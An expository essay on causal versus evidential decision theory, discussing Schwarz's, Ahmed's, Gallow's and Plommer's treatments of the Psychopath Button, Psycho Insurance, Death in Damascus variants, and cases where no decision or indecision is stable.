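Solomon then adds deliberation. He assumes that Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9 if he presses and 0.05 if he doesn't. If Paul is not risk averse, he reaches equilibrium when he is about 5% inclined to press. If he is risk averse, he can simply decide to refrain, which is the verdict Egan wanted.

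This result depends on Paul remaining at least 5% confident that he is a psychopath even if he refrains. Under Solomon's risk function, pressing is unattractive whenever that credence exceeds about 4.7%, so a decision to refrain is stable. In Schwarz's simple version, refraining shows that Paul isn't a psychopath, and pressing then looks attractive again. In that version, the same risk function would only reduce his inclination to press from 10% to about 5%.

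Solomon's main example gives his diagnosis some independent support. In the Frustrater, a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, you can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes. If a reliable predictor expected you to take one of the boxes, she put $100 in the other. If she expected you to take the envelope, she put $50 in each box. Ordinary CDT never recommends the envelope, because at least one box always has an expected value of $50 or more. Spencer and Wells think you should take the envelope, and Solomon's risk-averse deliberator ends up about 85% inclined to take it. Here too, people seem to want the safe option, and a modest aversion to risk moves CDT most of the way towards it.

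But Ahmed's button B is a problem for this explanation of Paul's case. If Solomon's Paul had a new button with the same payoffs, but pressing it were no evidence of psychopathy, his credence would still be 0.05 and the score would still be −7.25. He should therefore refuse this button too, even without a fee. Anyone who would press B but not A must be responding to the evidence that pressing A provides. If we lower Paul's credence to 0.01, he will gladly press the new button, but he will also be about 4% inclined to press Egan's. Risk aversion probably strengthens the intuition, but it doesn't explain the difference between the buttons.

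Solomon doesn't say whether this kind of risk aversion is rational. It applies to utilities themselves, so it goes beyond the fact that extra money matters less to the rich. Causalists who think it is rational can use it to defend refraining, and those who think it is a mistake can dismiss the intuition as mistaken too. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, explains the intuition differently, by arguing that a rational agent should allow for uncertainty about which decision theory is correct. With the numbers from Egan's story, CDT favours pressing by 5 and EDT favours refraining by 85. If these differences are comparable, a credence of 6% in EDT is enough to favour refraining. That could explain people's judgements about Paul, but it wouldn't show that CDT itself should recommend refraining.

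### Psycho Insurance

In his last chapter, Ahmed tries to show that CDT can lead an agent into a guaranteed loss. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz discusses the case, which Ahmed calls Psycho Insurance. You can press a button or leave it alone. If a reliable predictor expected you to press it, pressing costs you $1. Otherwise, pressing wins you $1. Before you learn the result, you can bet that her prediction was correct. The bet pays $0.50 if it was and costs $1.50 if it wasn't, so it is worth taking if you are more than 75% confident that she was right.

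| | She expected you to press | She expected you not to press |
|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Don't press, bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

Suppose you know that you will take the bet. Pressing then loses $0.50 whatever she predicted. If q is your credence that she expected you to press, not pressing is worth 0.5 − 2q, which is less than −0.5 when q is above one half. So it seems that anyone with such a credence who follows CDT will press, take the bet and lose $0.50 for certain. Ahmed calls this a diachronic Dutch book, a series of choices over time that guarantees a loss. EDT recommends not pressing.

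Schwarz assumes that the predictor can foresee what you will do even if you remain undecided, so the bet is always worth taking. There then appear to be three equilibria. In the first, you decide to press and expect to lose $0.50, but not pressing would seem to lose you $1.50. In the second, you decide not to press and expect to gain $0.50, while pressing would seem to lose you $0.50. In the third, you are evenly undecided. Each act then has an expected value of −$0.50, but the state as a whole is worth $0 because the prediction will match whatever you end up doing.

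Best-equilibrium CDT allows only the decision not to press. Even if q starts at 0.7, it shouldn't stay there. Once you are convinced that you shouldn't press, you will expect not to press and expect the predictor to have foreseen this. You never make the guaranteed loss. Permissive CDT accepts any ratifiable decision, so it seems to allow pressing. Schwarz takes this as a reason to prefer the best-equilibrium rule.

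The rule matters a lot here. When q is 0.7, pressing scores −$0.50 and not pressing scores −$0.90, so Skyrms's small steps would take you towards pressing. To avoid the loss, you have to go by the value of the state you could end up in and disregard which act currently looks better.

Schwarz isn't sure that permissive CDT allows the loss. Suppose you have decided to press. If you didn't press, you might still believe that the predictor had expected you to. You would then think she had made a mistake, so you would decline the bet and end up with $0. That is better than −$0.50, so the decision to press isn't stable. Schwarz compares this to the case of a two-boxer who is sure the opaque box is empty. If she had taken only that box, she might well have done so knowing it was empty.

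He applies this reasoning only to the decision to press, but it seems to work equally well against the decision not to press. If you have decided not to press, you believe the predictor foresaw that. If you had pressed anyway, you would have thought her mistaken, declined the bet and won $1, which is more than $0.50. So the argument that might defend permissive CDT also counts against the solution that best-equilibrium CDT recommends. Schwarz can keep that solution if you would still trust the predictor when acting against your decision, but then permissive CDT does allow the sure loss.

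In Weirich's version of Ahmed's complaint, the follower of CDT leaves the button alone and takes the bet, although pressing and not betting would have brought $0.50 more whatever the prediction was. Weirich replies that you directly control only the choice in front of you, so a sequence of choices can be rational even if another sequence would have been better. Schwarz adds that you couldn't rationally choose that other sequence as a plan, because the predictor would then have expected you to press, and you would lose $1.

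Other writers have continued the argument on both sides. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, then extend it to another diachronic Dutch book. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT in Newcomb Insurance, a related two-stage case of Ahmed's. Neal argues that the case would require a predictor who simulates people's thoughts, and that CDT may then be unstable, but reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision. This is close to Schwarz's approach, though Neal relies on the possibility that you are the simulation.

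### Two Buttons

Schwarz's preferred rule has a cost of its own, which he illustrates with a case called Two Buttons. You decide whether to press one button and then whether to press another. A predictor, whom you are certain is right, has foreseen both choices and set the payoffs accordingly:

| | She expected you to press only button 1 | She expected anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
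| Press only button 1 | $12 | $0 |
| Press only button 2 | $12 | $0 |
| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

If you choose a complete plan at the start, pressing both buttons is the only equilibrium. You expect $10, and any other plan would get you nothing. You can't settle on pressing only button 1, because the predictor would have foreseen it and pressing neither would then get you $15.

Now suppose you have pressed button 1. You can no longer get the $15, so not pressing button 2 has become an equilibrium. She will have foreseen that choice, and you will get $12 whether or not you press the button. Pressing it is also an equilibrium, but is worth only $10. Best-equilibrium CDT therefore requires you to stop. On this theory, you can't rationally continue the only plan you could rationally choose at the start, although nothing unexpected has happened. Permissive CDT allows you to continue.

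Schwarz doesn't see why your attitude to a plan should stay the same while you carry it out, if carrying it out would be irrational. Because of another example, he already accepts that best-equilibrium CDT sometimes lets you choose a plan as a whole but not carry it out step by step.

The recommendation to stop is also odd because, once you have pressed button 1, pressing button 2 gets you at least as much as leaving it alone whatever the predictor expected, and $10 more if she expected you to press both. The equilibrium at $12 exists only because you are certain that she predicted correctly. If you were 99% confident that she had foreseen your stopping, and otherwise thought she had expected you to press both, pressing button 2 would be worth $11.98 and leaving it alone $11.88. Stopping would then no longer be an equilibrium, and best-equilibrium CDT would let you finish the plan.

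## Problems in which no decision and no indecision is stable

Under best-equilibrium CDT, an agent should go for the best equilibrium, so there must be at least one. In Skyrms's model there always is, because he values indecision as a weighted average of the acts' expected utilities. If an agent is inclined only towards acts that tie for best, that average is as high as any act's expected utility, and she has no reason to change her inclinations.

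With two acts, such a point must exist. If settling on either act makes the other look better, and the scores change continuously as the agent's inclination shifts, the acts must tie somewhere in between. For more than two acts, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that a continuous rule for revising inclinations must leave at least one state of inclination unchanged.

In his 2021 post on problems without equilibria, Schwarz argues that the value of indecision is not always the average of the options' values. In Death in Damascus, with death worth −10 and survival 0, each city is worth −5 if you are evenly undecided, and so is your indecision on Skyrms's account. But if Death can also foresee how your indecision will be resolved, he will be waiting wherever you end up, so being undecided means certain death and is worth −10. You still don't know which city he is in,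 so deciding on either Aleppo or Damascus would give you an even chance of survival. Both cities therefore look better than staying undecided, but once you settle on one, the other looks better still.

Schwarz sharpens the case by supposing that Death perfectly foresees how indecision will be resolved but predicts straight decisions correctly only 60% of the time. An undecided person is sure to die, while someone who just decides on a city has a 40% chance of living. It's tempting to say that you should just pick a city, even though you will then think the other city would have given you a 60% chance of living.

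### Does Paul have an equilibrium?

Plommer had already objected to the average in 2015. Suppose a shelter is sending you two brothers, Tom and Tim, and a fair coin has settled whether they are both cats or both dogs. You agree to bet $100 that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. Each bet would be fair on its own, so their average expected payoff is 0. But you are certain to lose, because Tom's species determines which bet you make and also makes that bet lose. Plommer thinks an undecided agent is in the same position when a predictor foresees her final act.

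The point holds for any unstable choice between two acts, provided that what the agent finally does is the evidence about the state of the world. Write U_A(B) for the expected utility of B to someone who is certain she will do A. If the agent is inclined to A to degree p, then

value of being undecided = p · U_A(A) + (1 − p) · U_B(B)

value of doing A = p · U_A(A) + (1 − p) · U_B(A)

In an unstable problem, U_B(A) is greater than U_B(B), so A looks better than staying undecided. The same argument works for B, so every state of indecision is worse than both acts.

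In the simple version of the Psychopath Button, Paul's 10% state has an expected outcome of −9, while pressing and refraining are each worth 0 to someone in that state. By the test Schwarz applies to Death in Damascus, Paul's indecision isn't stable either. Plommer gets the same result with slightly different numbers. His Paul is inclined to press to degree 1/22, which is worth about −4.3. Schwarz says that all the problems in Ahmed's book have an equilibrium, even if their predictors can foresee how indecision is resolved. Paul's story has no predictor, but psychopathy can make indecision unstable in the same way that such a predictor can, if only psychopaths press even when they press out of indecision.

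Schwarz could reply that Paul's inclination is the only evidence here, and that the chance process that ends his indecision is no more likely to produce a press in a psychopath than in anyone else. The state is then worth 0 and remains stable. Plommer objects that this contradicts the story, in which pressing is supposed to give Paul evidence about himself. This objection seems too quick, because a strong inclination to press could still be a bad sign. But the 10% figure came from assuming that Paul is a psychopath if and only if he presses, so it needs another basis if people who aren't psychopaths sometimes press by chance.

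Plommer concludes that rationality can't require ratifiability in such cases, because no decision is ratifiable and "ought" implies "can". He agrees with Joyce about which credences Paul should end up with, and that Paul is free to perform either act. He thinks Joyce's only mistake is to allow the mixed acts too.

### A coin that Death can't predict

Ahmed turned Death's foresight into an objection to CDT in *Dicing with Death* (2014). The man in Damascus can now pay a small fee to let a coin choose his city, and Death can't predict the coin. If he chooses for himself, he will almost certainly die, whereas the coin gives him an even chance of surviving. But if he is evenly undecided between the cities, CDT gives each city the same score as a free coin toss, so it seems to imply that he shouldn't pay the fee.

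Schwarz replied in 2017, in a post that is also called *Dicing with death*. Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee the resolution of indecision but not the toss. Schwarz goes through all four combinations, this time with death at 0, survival at 10 and a fee of d:

| What Death can foresee | Average score with CDT | Average score with EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5, by staying undecided | 5 − d, by tossing the coin |
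| Only the coin | 5, by staying undecided | 0, by deciding on Aleppo |
| Only the resolution of indecision | 0, apparently by staying undecided | 5 − d, by tossing the coin |
| Both | 0, apparently by staying undecided | 0, whatever he does |

On this count CDT does better in two cases, worse in one, and equally well in one. The first two rows make CDT look slightly better than it is. The man who follows CDT does well there because an unpredictable process in his head chooses his city as the coin would, but for free. When Death can foresee only the coin, EDT is indifferent between the two cities, so the same process might break an evidentialist's tie and also give him 5.

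The case Ahmed had in mind is a problem for CDT because, Schwarz thinks, on a closer look CDT doesn't recommend indecision there. An undecided man is certain to die, so his state is worth 0, while either city looks worth 5 and the coin 5 − d. If he settles on one city, the other looks better. If he is certain to toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks just as safe and saves him the fee. CDT therefore endorses no act or state available to him, which Schwarz calls "a little awkward".

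Schwarz also tries to make this result look less bad. Suppose the man must give up both arms, instead of a small fee, to toss the coin. EDT still recommends tossing if life without arms is worth more than half as much to him as life with them. But a man who is sure he will toss can see that Death's location has nothing to do with any prediction of where he will end up. He could walk to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep his arms. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin because they assume some option must be rational and can see that going to either city isn't. If no option is rational here, ruling out the cities doesn't support the coin.

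He grants that some unstable states are better than others, judged by what each is worth to someone in it. By that measure the best state is a decision to toss the coin, which is Ahmed's answer. A causalist could use the measure to rank decisions when there is no equilibrium. But as Plommer notes, an act has the same causal and evidential score for someone who is certain to perform it, so this rule would agree with EDT in those cases, and the man would have to give up his arms.

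### Dionysos in Damascus

In the 2021 post Schwarz describes a case that, unlike the previous ones, has a stable option, but that option looks terrible. You can go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus or go to Homs. Dionysos has probably foreseen where you will end up, even if you get there through indecision. If he expects you in Aleppo or Damascus, he will be there to involve you in a somewhat unpleasant orgy. If he expects you in Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in the other two cities. Another god, Alastor, is waiting in Homs to torture you.

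| | He predicted Aleppo | He predicted Damascus | He predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Whichever of Aleppo and Damascus you decide on, the other looks better. If you are evenly undecided between them, each city looks worth −0.5, but being undecided is worth −1 because Dionysos will find you. If you decide on Homs, you can be confident that the gas is on its way, and −20 is better than −25, so going to Homs is the only ratifiable act.

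Schwarz thinks it is also the only equilibrium, though he isn't entirely sure. He adds that no stable state leaves you less than 60% inclined to go to Homs, but by his own definition there seems to be one. Suppose Dionysos is never wrong, and you are 10% inclined towards Homs and 45% towards each of the other cities. Your state is worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−20) = −2.9. Aleppo and Damascus are each worth 0.45 × (−1) + 0.45 × 0 + 0.1 × (−25) = −2.95, and Homs is worth −11. No act looks better than staying undecided, which is all that Schwarz's definition of stability requires. Best-equilibrium CDT would rank this state above a decision to be tortured.

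This way out is unappealing because you would have to keep a one-in-ten inclination towards Homs, which looks much worse than the other cities, just so that neither of those cities looks better than dithering. Schwarz may be assuming that a rational agent has no inclination towards an act that looks worse than another. That would explain his figure, since Homs doesn't look as good as the other cities until you are about 66% inclined to go there.

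Schwarz can imagine defending going to Homs much as he defends taking both boxes in Newcomb's Problem. Dionysos knew that you would be rational, so he has already prepared the gas. You might wish he had thought you irrational, since he would then have left you better options, but you can't change that now. But it seems crazy to choose torture over a mildly unpleasant evening. The argument against Aleppo applies equally to Damascus, so it gives you no reason to prefer one to the other, and you could simply go to either.

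### What to do without an equilibrium

Schwarz lists several responses causalists might give. They could keep the demand for stability and accept that you are in a rational dilemma, where whatever you do is wrong. They could apply the demand only to problems that have an equilibrium, and accept that decision theory doesn't cover the rest. They could say it is indeterminate whether you may go to Aleppo. Or they could look for a backup rule that ranks the unstable options.

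The most developed suggestion is to assess combinations of acts as well as single acts. For someone who is going to either Aleppo or Damascus but is evenly undecided which, "Aleppo or Damascus" is worth −0.5 and Homs is worth −10, so the combination passes a kind of ratifiability test. You pick the best combination that passes and discard every act outside it. If there is a stable state of indecision between the remaining acts, you should be in it, and if there isn't, you may do any of them. This rules out Homs. But if Paul's 10% state is unstable, the only combination that passes is "press or refrain", so he would be permitted to press.

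Schwarz doesn't choose between these responses, and repeatedly says he isn't sure. He does resist one attempt to avoid the problem. If being undecided is only a matter of having certain credences, as Arntzenius thinks, there may be no process whose outcome Death could foresee. But Schwarz wants a theory that tells an agent how to act as well as what to believe, and he doubts that this view avoids the problem anyway. Suppose Death predicts your acts with 60% accuracy, and his sister will kill you at once if you end up unsure where you are going. You had better not deliberate your way into uncertainty, but neither choice of city is ratifiable.

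### Gallow's objections

Gallow replied in the comments that there is still an equilibrium if indecision is a third option, worth −10 wherever Death is waiting. Brouwer's theorem still applies, and in the only equilibrium you give no credence to choosing indecision and equal credence to Aleppo and Damascus. But Gallow can't see how that differs from being undecided between them. The theory then both requires and forbids ending up undecided, which he calls "an outright contradiction". He concludes that a deliberational causalist shouldn't count indecision as an option.

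Schwarz agreed, but replied that a theory on which deliberation can end in indecision must allow that someone might punish indecision, either directly or by foreseeing its outcome. Gallow's equal split is an equilibrium only if its value is the average of the two cities' values, which leaves out the punishment. Once the punishment is counted, the theory doesn't recommend indecision, so it doesn't contradict itself.

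This answers the charge of contradiction, because the theorem guarantees an equilibrium only for a process that uses the average. But the theory then no longer recommends anything. It is also a little strange to count a state's low value against it when nobody can choose that state and everything the agent can choose is unstable too.

The alternative is to ignore the punishment, and Gallow explains what is wrong with that in a review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed. An evil genius has poisoned one of two vials, and if you choose a vial yourself, there is a 60% chance that it is the poisoned one. For a small fee, you can let a coin choose, which lowers the risk to 50%. Joyce says you should deliberate until you are evenly undecided, refuse the coin, and then just pick a vial. Yet if you first had to decide whether to use the coin or pick a vial later, then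 according to CDT you should pay for the coin. CDT considers what a future pick would indicate about the poison, but not what a present choice would. Gallow can't see why the timing should matter, since you pick after deliberating either way.

His own theory compares acts by the difference they make. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* (2020), argues that EDT is right to care about news but cares about the wrong kind. An act can be evidence about what the world has already provided, which you should ignore, or about how much the act itself will improve things, which you shouldn't. With two acts, he recommends A over B if

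U_A(A) − U_A(B) > U_B(B) − U_B(A)

Suppose Death is 90% likely to be in Damascus if you go there, but only 60% likely to be in Aleppo if you go there. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, going to Aleppo is evidence that you are doing 2 worse, in expectation, than you would have done in Damascus. Going to Damascus is evidence that you are doing 8 worse than you would have done in Aleppo. On Gallow's view, you should therefore go to Aleppo, however likely you thought you were to go there. In Newcomb's Problem, taking both boxes always gets you £1,000 more than taking one, so Gallow still recommends taking both.

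The theory also gives Egan's verdict that Paul should refrain, even though refraining isn't ratifiable. With the original credences, pressing indicates that he is doing 85 worse than if he had refrained, while refraining indicates that he is doing only about 5 worse than if he had pressed. In the Dionysos case, going to Aleppo indicates that you are doing 9 better than you would in Homs, while going to Homs indicates that you are doing only 5 better than you would in Aleppo. Gallow therefore recommends Aleppo or Damascus. If the gas were worth −30 instead of −25, the 5 would become 10 and he would recommend Homs.

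Problems with three or more acts are harder, because these comparisons can form a cycle. Gallow starts with the strongest preference and works down, dropping any that would complete a cycle. He admits that in esoteric cases this method selects an act that would do less good than some alternative whatever the world is like. Few causalists will like that, since the main argument for taking both boxes is that it does better whatever the demon predicted. Schwarz said only that he needed to read and think about the proposal.

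### Two ways to lose money

A causalist with no advice to give might be open to exploitation. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy at most one. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted you wouldn't buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. At least one box must contain money, so you must give at least one of them a 50% chance or more of containing $3. That box's expected value is at least $0.50 above its price, and CDT seems to tell you to buy it. But any box you actually buy is 75% likely to be empty, so you lose $0.25 on average.

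Now suppose the seller makes this offer on Tuesday, and on Monday you can pay her $0.20 to avoid it. If you expect to follow CDT on Tuesday, you will pay, because you expect to lose more than $0.20 by taking Tuesday's offer. You get nothing for the $0.20, although you could have kept it by refusing both offers.

In *More troublesome sequential choices* (2021), Schwarz denies that you should buy a box. Buying either box is unratifiable, and so is buying nothing. If the seller can't predict how your indecision will be resolved, you should remain undecided between the boxes. Each then has an even chance of holding $3, so you make $0.50 on average and do better than a follower of EDT, who buys nothing. You therefore have no reason to pay on Monday.

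If she can foresee it, Tuesday's problem has no equilibrium. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, though nothing in his theory yet supports this intuition. If it is right, the loss disappears again. If decision theory instead gives no verdict, and she expects to do something stupid on Tuesday, he thinks it is reasonable for her to spend $0.20 on preventing it. Either way, CDT never recommends a series of choices that adds up to a sure loss.

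Oesterheld and Conitzer had already considered an appeal to ratifiability, and they don't think it's safe to rely on unpredictability. The buyer might be a computer program whose code the seller has read. Even if the buyer has a coin the seller can't predict, she could leave both boxes empty whenever she expects him to use it. They want a theory that also gives good advice to predictable agents, and for those agents Schwarz has only the intuition that they shouldn't buy.

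The other case worries him more. In Utility Cycle, from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* (2021), you take one of three boxes, and a predictor has filled them according to where she thinks you will end up:

| She predicted you would end up with | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

After taking a box, you can pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C, or C for A. Suppose you took A and the predictor is reliable enough for you to ignore her mistakes. If you keep A, she foresaw that, and B holds $100 more than A. If you swap, she foresaw that too, so A contains a demand for $100 and B is empty. Either way, B is worth $100 more than A, so swapping looks $40 better after the fee. (Gallow's predictor is right only 80% of the time, which reduces the advantage to $10.) The same holds whichever box you took. So according to CDT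 you should pay, and you end up losing $60, although you could have taken B at the start and kept it for free.

Schwarz believes that the choice of a first box has no equilibrium, but this seems to rest on a slip. He says you end up with −$160 if the predictor has foreseen your first choice, but that would be the result of paying the fee and keeping the first box. You swap it for a box that holds $0, so you lose only $60. Being evenly undecided is then worth −$60, and in that state so is choosing either box, which makes the indecision stable. The trouble comes entirely from the swap, where CDT's advice is definite.

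Schwarz concedes that the advice is odd. Gallow compares the loss to a tragedy of the commons, in which your earlier and later selves each act rationally and together do badly. Schwarz rejects the comparison because such tragedies can't arise among agents who care only about the same total, and both selves want you to end up with as much money as possible. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's Problem. The predictor knows who will swap, so a causalist who takes A finds a bill for $100 in it, whereas an evidentialist who takes A finds it empty.

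That explains why swapping is the better choice once you hold the box, but it is a weaker excuse than in Newcomb's Problem. As Schwarz admits, the causalist's options are no worse at the start, when the three boxes always hold $0, $100 and −$100 in some order. Gallow also accepts that you should pay to swap, so someone who follows his alternative to CDT also loses the $60.
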